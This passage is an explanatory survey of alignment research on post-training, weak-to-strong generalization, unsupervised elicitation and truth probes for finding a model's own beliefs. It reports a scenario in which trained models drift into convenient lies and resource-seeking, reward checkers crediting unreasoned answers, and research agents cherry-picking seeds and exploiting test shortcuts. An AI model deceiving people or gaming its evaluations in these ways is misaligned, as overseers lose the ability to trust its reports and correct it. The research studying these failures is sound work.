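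The difference also showed in behaviour. On a test of common sense, one base model scored 20.1%, its fine-tuned copy 19.6% and its reinforcement-learning copy 50.5%. Shi and colleagues traced such gains to a small set of features. Switching these features off made the trained model worse, and strengthening them in the base model made it better, even on tasks not used to find them. This is good evidence that much of the improvement came from strengthening features the base model already had.

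Crosscoders can mislead in both directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the standard version often shrinks a feature to nothing in the base model although the base model has it, which makes the feature look new. After correcting for this in a small Gemma model, they still found features specific to the chat version, including several for refusing requests and one for false information. The feature for false information is awkward for the pointing view, which expects concepts related to truth to come from pretraining. (The finding concerns a single layer, so the base model may well represent falsehood in some other way.)

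*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a crosscoder misses a feature that fine-tuning has added. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at once, and it tends to use them for what the two models share, because that accounts for most of the activity. It can therefore miss a small new feature even if that feature has a large effect on behaviour. A dictionary trained only on the base model contains no entries for features that appear later.

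When features carry over, it shows that post-training reuses a great deal, but it could still add something new, just as two books can share almost all their vocabulary and make different arguments. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) also point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that features inherited from human text may be easier to interpret than features a model develops during post-training. Researchers would then find mostly inherited features even if post-training had produced many others.

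### If reinforcement learning outgrows pretraining

We can expect a language model to have human concepts because it learned to predict human writing. Reinforcement learning, which trained MuZero without any human writing, favours whatever distinctions help the model earn reward. Some of these will match human concepts, because people often face the same problems. But a label can only select a concept that the model has and that people can recognise in its behaviour, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee either condition.

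An automatic reward, like human ratings, is only a proxy for what people want. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one mathematics problem at a time. On hard problems, the checker sometimes rewarded a right answer that had no valid reasoning behind it, such as a response to a geometry question that contained only the number 40. Training on many of the hard problems made the model worse at mathematics overall. Easy and medium problems, which the model could often solve properly, were much safer to train on.

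Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects reinforcement learning to have a significant effect on a model's character once developers use more computing power for it than for pretraining. *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, begins with a pretrained model that understands most human concepts well. Training then selects an honest and helpful character, much as proponents of the pointing view hope. In the scenario, further training on long, difficult tasks gradually distorts that character. The model's concept of honesty comes to allow convenient turns of phrase, and then lies that seem necessary to finish a task. Habits that began as ways of being helpful, such as gathering resources, become goals in themselves.

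Marks and colleagues describe post-training as mainly selecting and refining a character learned in pretraining, and they offer some reasons to expect less change. They argue that reusing the machinery for simulating people is an easy way to fit the new training data, so learning should favour it over building something from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They also report an impression, which they did not measure, that their account remained as good a guide to AI behaviour during 2025, although developers greatly increased post-training that year. The forelimb comparison is also consistent with Kokotajlo's view, because someone who had only seen a flipper could predict little about what a hand does.

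Another possible answer is that reinforcement learning teaches less than the computing power it uses would suggest. A pass-or-fail mark on a 10,000-word attempt carries at most one bit of information, while pretraining on a text of the same length provides feedback on every word. So for the same amount of text, reinforcement learning gives the model far less information about what people want. This is only partly reassuring, because each win or loss in the Go example carries just as little information.

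Marks and colleagues accept that networks can learn to pursue goals without human examples, and they expect the argument that post-training only draws out existing abilities to weaken as training grows. They think the risk is greatest where a model works in settings unlike anything in human text, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly. The evidence they cite is mixed. In one experiment, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining. In another, by Donoway and colleagues, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch.

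Developers could look for the distortion Kokotajlo describes by fitting a probe for honesty before reinforcement learning and applying it at intervals during training. If the probe began to classify convenient lies as honest, that would be a warning. If it kept working, the concept would probably have survived, but developers would still need to intervene on the probe's direction, as in the backtracking experiments, to see whether it affected the model's honesty.

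## Experiments with weak labels and with none

If supervision only has to select a concept the model already has, a strong model should do better than whoever labelled its training data. This is hard to test with human labellers on questions beyond human ability, because nobody could grade the answers. In 2023 Burns and colleagues used a small model as the labeller. They knew the correct answers, so they could measure how much a larger model trained on the small model's labels outperformed it.

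### How much of the gap weak labels close

They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on those labels. Another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels, gave the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with good supervision. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student does better than its supervisor, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much better:

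PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. The student was a linear probe on DINO, a newer network that had learned from images without labels. The probe reached 74.9% accuracy when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's, so the PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

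The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tried 22 standard language datasets, recast as yes/no questions about such things as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They also tried chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two chatbot answers human raters preferred. (Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning.)

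Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level, and larger students tended to recover more. On chess, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it fell as the student grew and was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how developers train models on human judgements, so Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

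Beating the supervisor is also an easy standard to meet. Somerstep and colleagues proposed a stricter one, that a student trained on weak labels should do better than the same model without them. Some of the chess students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did not meet this standard, because they solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no fine-tuning.

On chess puzzles, crossing a large gap between supervisor and student in several small steps raised PGR, especially for the largest students. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. The same procedure brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

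### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student's answer towards the supervisor's, whether or not the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks with a "confidence loss", which pulls the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's answer and its own:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

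For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor had the most influence at the start. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. Here the student's answer rounds to 1, so with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. The student can therefore learn the task from the supervisor and still keep its own answer on particular questions.

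With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. This fits the pointing view well, because reinforcing a student's own answers only helps if they are already better than the supervisor's. Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method would also reinforce any mistake the student was confident about. The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they could set the rounding threshold to make half the answers in each batch "yes". In practice, people may not know the right proportion.

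### When students copy mistakes

Under ordinary fine-tuning, students learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it could not have been memorising them and must have been learning the supervisor's typical errors.

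On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 over training to the end, but Burns and colleagues needed the correct labels to find that moment. When they chose the stopping point using weak labels, they lost about 0.10 of that improvement. The confidence loss reduced the problem considerably.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors. The pointing view predicts this, but the result depends on the kind of error. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students learned that pattern much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors.

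In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's opinion of the answer, so that a student could fit the labels just by repeating it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with it. The students had the same pretrained knowledge as before, but the supervisor's opinion was now extremely easy to select. This is good evidence for the worry that a model trained on human labels will become a human simulator, at least when it already has a good model of the people labelling its data.

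Burns and colleagues list two important differences between their experiments and the real problem, both of which would tend to make the results look better than they should. The first is imitation saliency. Their student models' training gave them no particular reason to learn how small language models make mistakes, but training on human writing gives a model every reason to learn how people do. The second is pretraining leakage. The students' training data probably included human answers to similar questions, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text, and a model might represent it in a form that is harder to bring out. The DINO experiment avoids leakage because DINO was trained without class labels, but the kinds of object in a photograph are probably among the easiest concepts for an image network to find.

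### How accessible the right answers were

The study also compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to elicit what a student knew. On seven language tasks, a prompt containing five correctly labelled examples worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest it was competitive with full fine-tuning on many tasks. With weak labels in the prompt, the largest students did at least as well as after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting. One would expect this if fine-tuning mostly selects a concept. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting in particular, because prompting works best on tasks that resemble something in the pretraining text.

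Their experiments with linear probes complicate this account. A probe trained with correct labels on the pretrained model's final layer averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82%, so no single direction in that layer fully captured the right answers. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels, froze it and trained a new probe with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, which closed 60% of the difference and was noticeably better than the weakly trained model's own answers.

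Training on flawed labels thus made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though its outputs still repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Training may have made an existing concept more salient, or it may have assembled a better version from parts already there, and this experiment is not enough to tell which. The result does suggest a practical method of first training on weak labels to bring the concept out, then finding its direction with a simpler technique. But this probe needed correct labels, which people can't provide for questions beyond human ability, so they would have to find the direction without them.

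Training without labels can also raise salience. Before training students on weak reward-modelling labels, Burns and colleagues trained them to predict the text of the conversations and answers, with no indication of which answers the raters preferred. PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and reached 0.3 to 0.4 when they also stopped training at the best moment. People or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the text may have contained information about what a good answer looks like.

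Correct labels on easy cases are another substitute for expert labels, and they also gave mixed results. Models trained only on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though including harder examples generally helped.

### Theories of what a student keeps and discards

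It is not obvious why a model trained to reproduce wrong labels should give right answers. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain it for models whose features stay fixed, so that fine-tuning only learns how to weigh them. They measure how far a student trained on weak labels falls short of one trained on correct labels, as an average squared difference between their predictions:

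shortfall ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here *y* lists the correct labels for *n* examples. P_w keeps the part of those labels that the weak model can reproduce from its main features, so (I − P_w) *y* is the part it gets wrong. P_s keeps the part of those errors that the strong model can reproduce from its own main features. The strong model repeats that part on new examples. It may memorise the remaining errors during training, but they have almost no effect on new examples.

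Their toy example shows how this works. The correct answer *y* is a random number with an average square of 1, and the weak model sees only a mixture of *y* and noise. Its best prediction is 0.6*y* plus some of that noise. The missing 0.4*y* adds 0.16 to its squared error and the noise adds 0.24, for a total of 0.40. The strong model has one feature equal to *y* and a great many random ones. Trained on the weak model's predictions, it learns to answer 0.6*y* and uses the random features to memorise the noise, so it fits its training labels almost perfectly. On new examples the memorised noise contributes almost nothing, which leaves an error of 0.16 from the missing 0.4*y*, less than half the weak model's error.

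The student benefits here because it has no feature for the supervisor's noise. If it had a feature that tracked the noise exactly, it would learn to match the supervisor's predictions completely, and its error would return to 0.40. Modelling the supervisor better would make this student less accurate, which is a simple mathematical case of the human-simulator problem.

Researchers need no labels for the task to estimate the overlap between what the weak model cannot learn and what the strong one can. Xue and colleagues estimated it for 52 language models and 150 small networks that predict properties of molecules, and found that a smaller overlap went with a lower student error. This held even when they fine-tuned whole language models, a case the theory does not cover. In each comparison they kept the student the same and varied the supervisor, so the results are better evidence about choosing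 a supervisor than about which students will do well.

Xue and colleagues take the student's features as given. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask what happens if pretraining has not supplied them. In their model, the correct answer depends on one direction in the data. Pretraining finds the direction along which the data vary most, which has to lie fairly close to the one that determines the answer, but it does not determine which end corresponds to which answer. The weak labels provide that information, which takes a single bit, as it did for the sentiment direction in GPT-2. The student then trains on the weak labels.

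An adaptation of an earlier theorem shows that, for a class of hard concepts and a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, a student starting from a random direction makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels. If pretraining starts the student near the right direction, training provably keeps it there and pulls it closer until the supervisor's bias and the randomness of the updates stop it. The student beats its supervisor if it stops closer to the right direction than the supervisor is. For three example functions, the proof guarantees this pull only within 0.6° to 6.1° of the right direction, depending on the function, though in simulations it worked from as far as about 50° away.

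Yao and colleagues also tested versions of two language models saved during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models with about a billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later ones did better, and then performance levelled off. Students also performed better when a linear probe could read the concept more accurately from the same version of the model. In one comparison, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. Some correlation is expected, because the students were linear classifiers on frozen activations and should do well wherever a probe does.

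The results support the idea that a language model needs pretrained concepts before weak labels can help it much. But a student can beat its supervisor without already having the concept. Yao and colleagues note that other theorists have found weak-to-strong generalization in models with no pretraining, for example when strong regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions) stops the student from fitting the errors in the weak labels.

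Real fine-tuning also changes a model's features. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a two-layer student network whose pretraining has narrowed the concept's direction down to a subspace of *s* dimensions, out of *d* in total, without identifying the direction itself. This case falls between pointing at a finished concept and teaching a new one. The student generates examples that lie mostly in this subspace, the weak model scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores. The student provably finds the direction after a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2) and hardly depends on *d*. It also keeps its features for other tasks, provided those tasks have more neurons than the target or count for less in the overall score.

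In a simulation with 128 of 1,024 dimensions, the student's neurons came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps if they started with some alignment. The student also kept its features for another task. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct scores had not finished after 20 million steps, and it had already shifted the other task's features towards the new task.

The comparison is limited evidence about weak labels, however, because the two procedures also used different examples and treated the scores differently. Awano and Suzuki guarantee the student no more than its supervisor's accuracy on the target task. The student's advantage is that it keeps abilities the specialised supervisor never had. Awano and Suzuki's analysis excludes the final layer, which turns features into a score.

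### Labels from the model itself

If a model already has the concept, it might not need a supervisor's labels at all. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label its own training data. It looks for a set of labels *D* with the highest score

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

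The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model predicts each label from the others in its prompt. If it gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If each probability is 0.5, as in random guessing, the sum is 4 × ln 0.5, or about −2.8. Labels that follow a single concept the model understands should predict one another well. Labels that are all "true" will too, so the score also penalises contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be correct, and if answer A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

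Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where *T* is a "temperature" that drops over time. A change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 61% chance of being kept at the start, when *T* is 10, but only about a 2% chance by the thousandth step. The search can therefore move away from a bad set of labels early on. On one task it performed fairly well even when all the starting labels were wrong.

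The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels the search produced. These were the accuracies, in per cent, compared with training on other labels:

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Separating truth from common misconceptions | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
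| Judging which answer is more helpful and harmless | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Predicting a blogger's gender | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

With its own labels, the model scored within about a point of what it scored with correct labels on three tasks. On the fourth, the gender task, people were right only about 60% of the time, and the model's own labels drew out more of its existing ability than human labels did. The method also beat contrast-consistent search, Burns's earlier way of looking for truth without labels, by 10 to 28 points on the first three tasks. Randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy worked less well, so tolerance of noise doesn't explain the results.

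The misconceptions task is particularly relevant because a model that reported common beliefs would do badly on it. The result shows that the model could tell truth from popular error. But experts know the answers to these questions and have written about them, so it doesn't show whether the model could tell truth from the best human opinion. The researchers also couldn't check whether the test questions were in Llama's pretraining data.

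Although the method uses no outside labels, people still point the model at a concept by writing the prompt, choosing the examples and deciding what counts as a contradiction. For mathematics and truthfulness, a prompt that asks whether a claim is true seems to be enough to identify the concept. The experiment with poems about the sun showed that the prompt isn't enough when it suggests a concept other than the intended one. Ruling out contradictions mattered less on the misconceptions task than on helpfulness, where the search nearly always gave every example the same label without that rule.

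The same approach worked on a much larger model. Anthropic's researchers had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on 5,000 of these pairs and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another assistant with a reward model built from the human labels Anthropic uses in production. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. People can judge most of these tasks, so the experiment shows that a model's own labels can replace good human ones, but not that they stay reliable where human judgement fails.

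### Automated research on weak supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Each agent had its own starting direction, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached at most 0.23.

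A PGR of 0.97 means that the student did almost as well as it would have with correct labels. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, which makes it easier to find a method that suits one particular test. Wen and colleagues report that the agents sometimes cherry-picked random seeds. On mathematics and code, the agents also found shortcuts that needed neither the weak labels nor the student's knowledge. For instance, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. The researchers therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat data and kept mathematics and code for testing whether the methods transferred.

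Several of the best methods used the student's own representations to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the student's activations that behaved like a judgement of which answer was better. The weak labels determined which end of the direction meant "better". The method then gave more weight to examples where the direction and the weak label agreed, and refined the student by rewarding confident answers that stayed the same when the two options swapped places. The weak labels helped identify the concept, but much of the detail came from the student's activations.

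Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, used Bayes' rule to combine the two models' predictions. Suppose the untrained student gives answer B an 80% chance of being better, or odds of 4 to 1, but the supervisor's label favours A. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on examples like this, its label divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds are still about 2.7 to 1 in favour of B, so the student trains on a label that gives B a 73% chance. The full method also estimates from the data how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example, and updates that estimate as the student improves.

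Some methods did well while relying less on the student's representations. One method trained first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68, far above the human baseline. Better use of the weak labels therefore probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

The methods transferred unevenly. The highest-scoring method also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system, it improved performance by only half a point, which was within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences between answers were too faint to correct the weak labels. The researchers suspect that the model had knowledge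 they failed to draw out, since they only asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

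## Searching for a model's own judgement of truth

Truth is probably the hardest concept to single out inside a model, because labels from people fit human opinion at least as well as they fit truth. Since 2022 researchers have looked for a direction in models' activations that represents truth, at first without labels and then with labels on simple statements. They have found directions that separate true statements from false ones well, but have had much less success in showing that a direction follows the model's own judgement rather than something that usually agrees with it.

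### A search that uses no labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the method that accompanied Burns's argument that truth takes only a few bits to select. The method needs no labels because it looks for a direction that obeys two rules of logic: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be.

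The method starts with contrast pairs. Each pair is a question such as "Are cats mammals?" written out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so one version is true and the other false. The method runs both versions through the model and records the activations. The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word, which doesn't indicate on its own whether the answer is true. The method therefore subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. After this normalization the two groups have the same average, so they no longer form separate clusters.

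A linear probe then turns each version's activations into a probability that it is true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

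Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" a probability of 0.3. The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01, and the confidence term is 0.3², or 0.09, for a total loss of 0.10. The loss would be 0.25 if both versions got 0.5, and 1.45 if both got 0.9. To answer the question, the method averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, 0.8 and 1 − 0.3, to get 0.75.

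If the probe had given "Yes" 0.3 and "No" 0.8, the loss would also have been 0.10. So the method can find a line with truth at one end and falsehood at the other, but it can't identify which end is which. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some answers. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the ends without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the end where the combination falls should be the false one.

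They tested the method on ten datasets with six models, but left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test datasets. The method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own zero-shot answers, given without any examples in the prompt, were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and 62.8% without it. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Christiano read the results as showing that the method closed about half the gap to the supervised probe. On these averages, it closed 24% of the gap from the adjusted answers and 40% from the unadjusted ones.

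To mislead the models, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. One model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the search's accuracy stayed above 82%. This suggests that the model still represented the right answers when it gave wrong ones. However, correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model's answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

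### Other features that pass the test

The method assumes that few features other than truth obey these rules. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by researchers at Google, proves that any yes/no property of the questions can obey them perfectly. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question contains an even number of words and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives p₊ = *h* and p₋ = 1 − *h* is always consistent, because its two probabilities add up to 1, and always confident, because one of them is 0. Its loss is therefore zero, even though it ignores truth. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, shows that a less confident probe's answers can be reversed on any set of questions without changing the loss.

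These theorems show that properties other than truth can satisfy the loss equally well, but a linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never find them. The researchers therefore tested whether the method would pick up an irrelevant feature. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In many runs, the method sorted the prompts perfectly by that last word and did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Two simpler unsupervised methods did the same.

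A more realistic version added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The researchers point out that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt. In another test, the prompt showed Alice answering questions correctly, except that she got those about companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answers about companies, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right ones.

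A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right answers were still decodable, but something else was more salient. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), normalization removes the most salient difference within the pairs, and the original method assumes that the next most salient one is knowledge. The logical rules seem to add little. Burns and colleagues had found that using just the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most gave 70.1% accuracy, about a point less than the full method.

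Burns had hoped that the remaining candidates would be few enough to list and tell apart. The Google researchers disagreed, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, later credited the work in a review with bringing the unsupervised search for knowledge to a wide audience. But he thought the results were somewhat overstated and the original method was no longer especially promising.

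### Why the word "not" breaks a probe

Labels on simple factual statements are easy to get, so other researchers trained probes on those. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt one such probe for a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. Trained on other subjects, it judged scientific facts correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

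In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure geometrically. They found two directions in several models. Along the first, true statements lie at one end and false ones at the other, whether or not they contain "not". The second works the same way for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones, so it tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not". If each direction runs from −1 to 1, the four kinds of statement have these positions:

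| Statement | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 |

The two directions are interchangeable on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those may use any mixture of them. If it gives the second direction twice the weight of the first, the true statement "Paris is not in Japan" scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the probe classifies it as false. It will get every negated statement wrong, which would explain accuracy below chance.

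Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe separate the directions. The resulting classifier in *Truth is Universal* correctly classified 95% of the lies and truths that a model produced in a set of realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found the same two directions in Llama-2, along with a third for whether a statement contains a negation. In reply to a commenter, Bürger could not rule out that the general truth direction was a combination of other features that happened to work on these statements, rather than a basic feature.

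*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that the two directions were not exact opposites. A statement's distance from "true" therefore does not fully determine how false the model represents it to be.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested how well a direction found on one subject works on others. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The probes were not simply measuring how likely the text was. Among negated translations, the model tended to assign lower probability to true statements than to false ones, and a probe trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on datasets like this.

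They also intervened on the activations, using a truth direction computed by subtracting the average activation of false statements about cities from that of true ones. Adding this direction to false statements about Spanish words moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers 85% of the way to those it gave for true statements. A direction from an ordinary trained probe moved them only 33% of the way, although it was about as accurate at classifying statements. This is good evidence that the model used something along the first direction. But a direction computed in the same way from likely and unlikely text moved the answers 70% of the way, despite being a poor guide to truth, so a large effect does not prove that a direction represents truth.

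### Models trained to err on cue

Most of these experiments used statements that the model had not written. A truth probe would be more useful on a model's own wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such answers by fine-tuning 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. For example, when an addition problem contains Bob's name, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

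The researchers trained probes on questions addressed to Alice and tested them on questions addressed to Bob. For Alice's questions, the right answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either, but for Bob's questions the two can differ. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe closed 89% of the gap in this score between the model's untruthful and truthful contexts.

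Mallen and colleagues then made the test harder by training probes only on Alice's easiest questions and testing them on Bob's hardest ones, as a stand-in for questions people cannot check. The best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, so it closed about 75% of the gap between those two. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answers, so they used the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This rule needs no labels for Bob's questions.

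Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's. This result undermines the main reason for using a method without labels, which is that such a method can learn from questions nobody can label. One advantage of contrast-consistent search was that versions that did well on Alice's questions usually did well on Bob's too, whereas some supervised probes that did very well on Alice's questions reproduced Bob's mistakes.

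These results are encouraging for the pointing view, since a few thousand labels on easy questions were enough to select something that stayed accurate on harder ones, even while the model was giving wrong answers. But the setting was favourable, because the fine-tuning had rewarded each model for correct answers in Alice's contexts, which may have made truth more salient, and because the mistakes followed simple rules. A model that deceives people to achieve a goal might represent what it knows quite differently.

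### What would count as a belief

Even a probe that passes all these tests might not have found anything that deserves to be called a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a statement does not change the verdict and negating the statement reverses it. It should be uniform, so that one way of reading it works for statements about cities, numbers and job applicants. And the model should use it when generating text.

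None of the standards is enough by itself. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists". They can test coherence without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But a character's opinions can also be coherent, as the Alice experiments showed. Use is difficult to test because a liar relies on true beliefs as much as an honest person does. If altering a representation changes a model's answers, researchers still have to work out whether the model was using it as a belief.

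Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the standards and found large models strong on accuracy and use but only moderately coherent. Directions trained on varied data were consistent across subjects. By these standards, it is becoming reasonable to say that large models have something like beliefs, at least about ordinary facts.

The standards are less helpful for deciding whose beliefs a probe has found. A representation of expert human opinion would be accurate on settled questions, mostly coherent and uniform across subjects. A chatbot trained on human ratings would also have every reason to use it. It could therefore meet all four standards and still be a human simulator. The experiments described so far separate truth from some of its rivals but not from this one:

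| Test | Rival it can separate from truth | Rival it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Negated statements (Levinstein and Herrmann; Bürger and colleagues) | How closely the words are associated | Common belief |
| Improbable but true statements (Marks and Tegmark) | How likely the text is | Common belief; being easy to verify |
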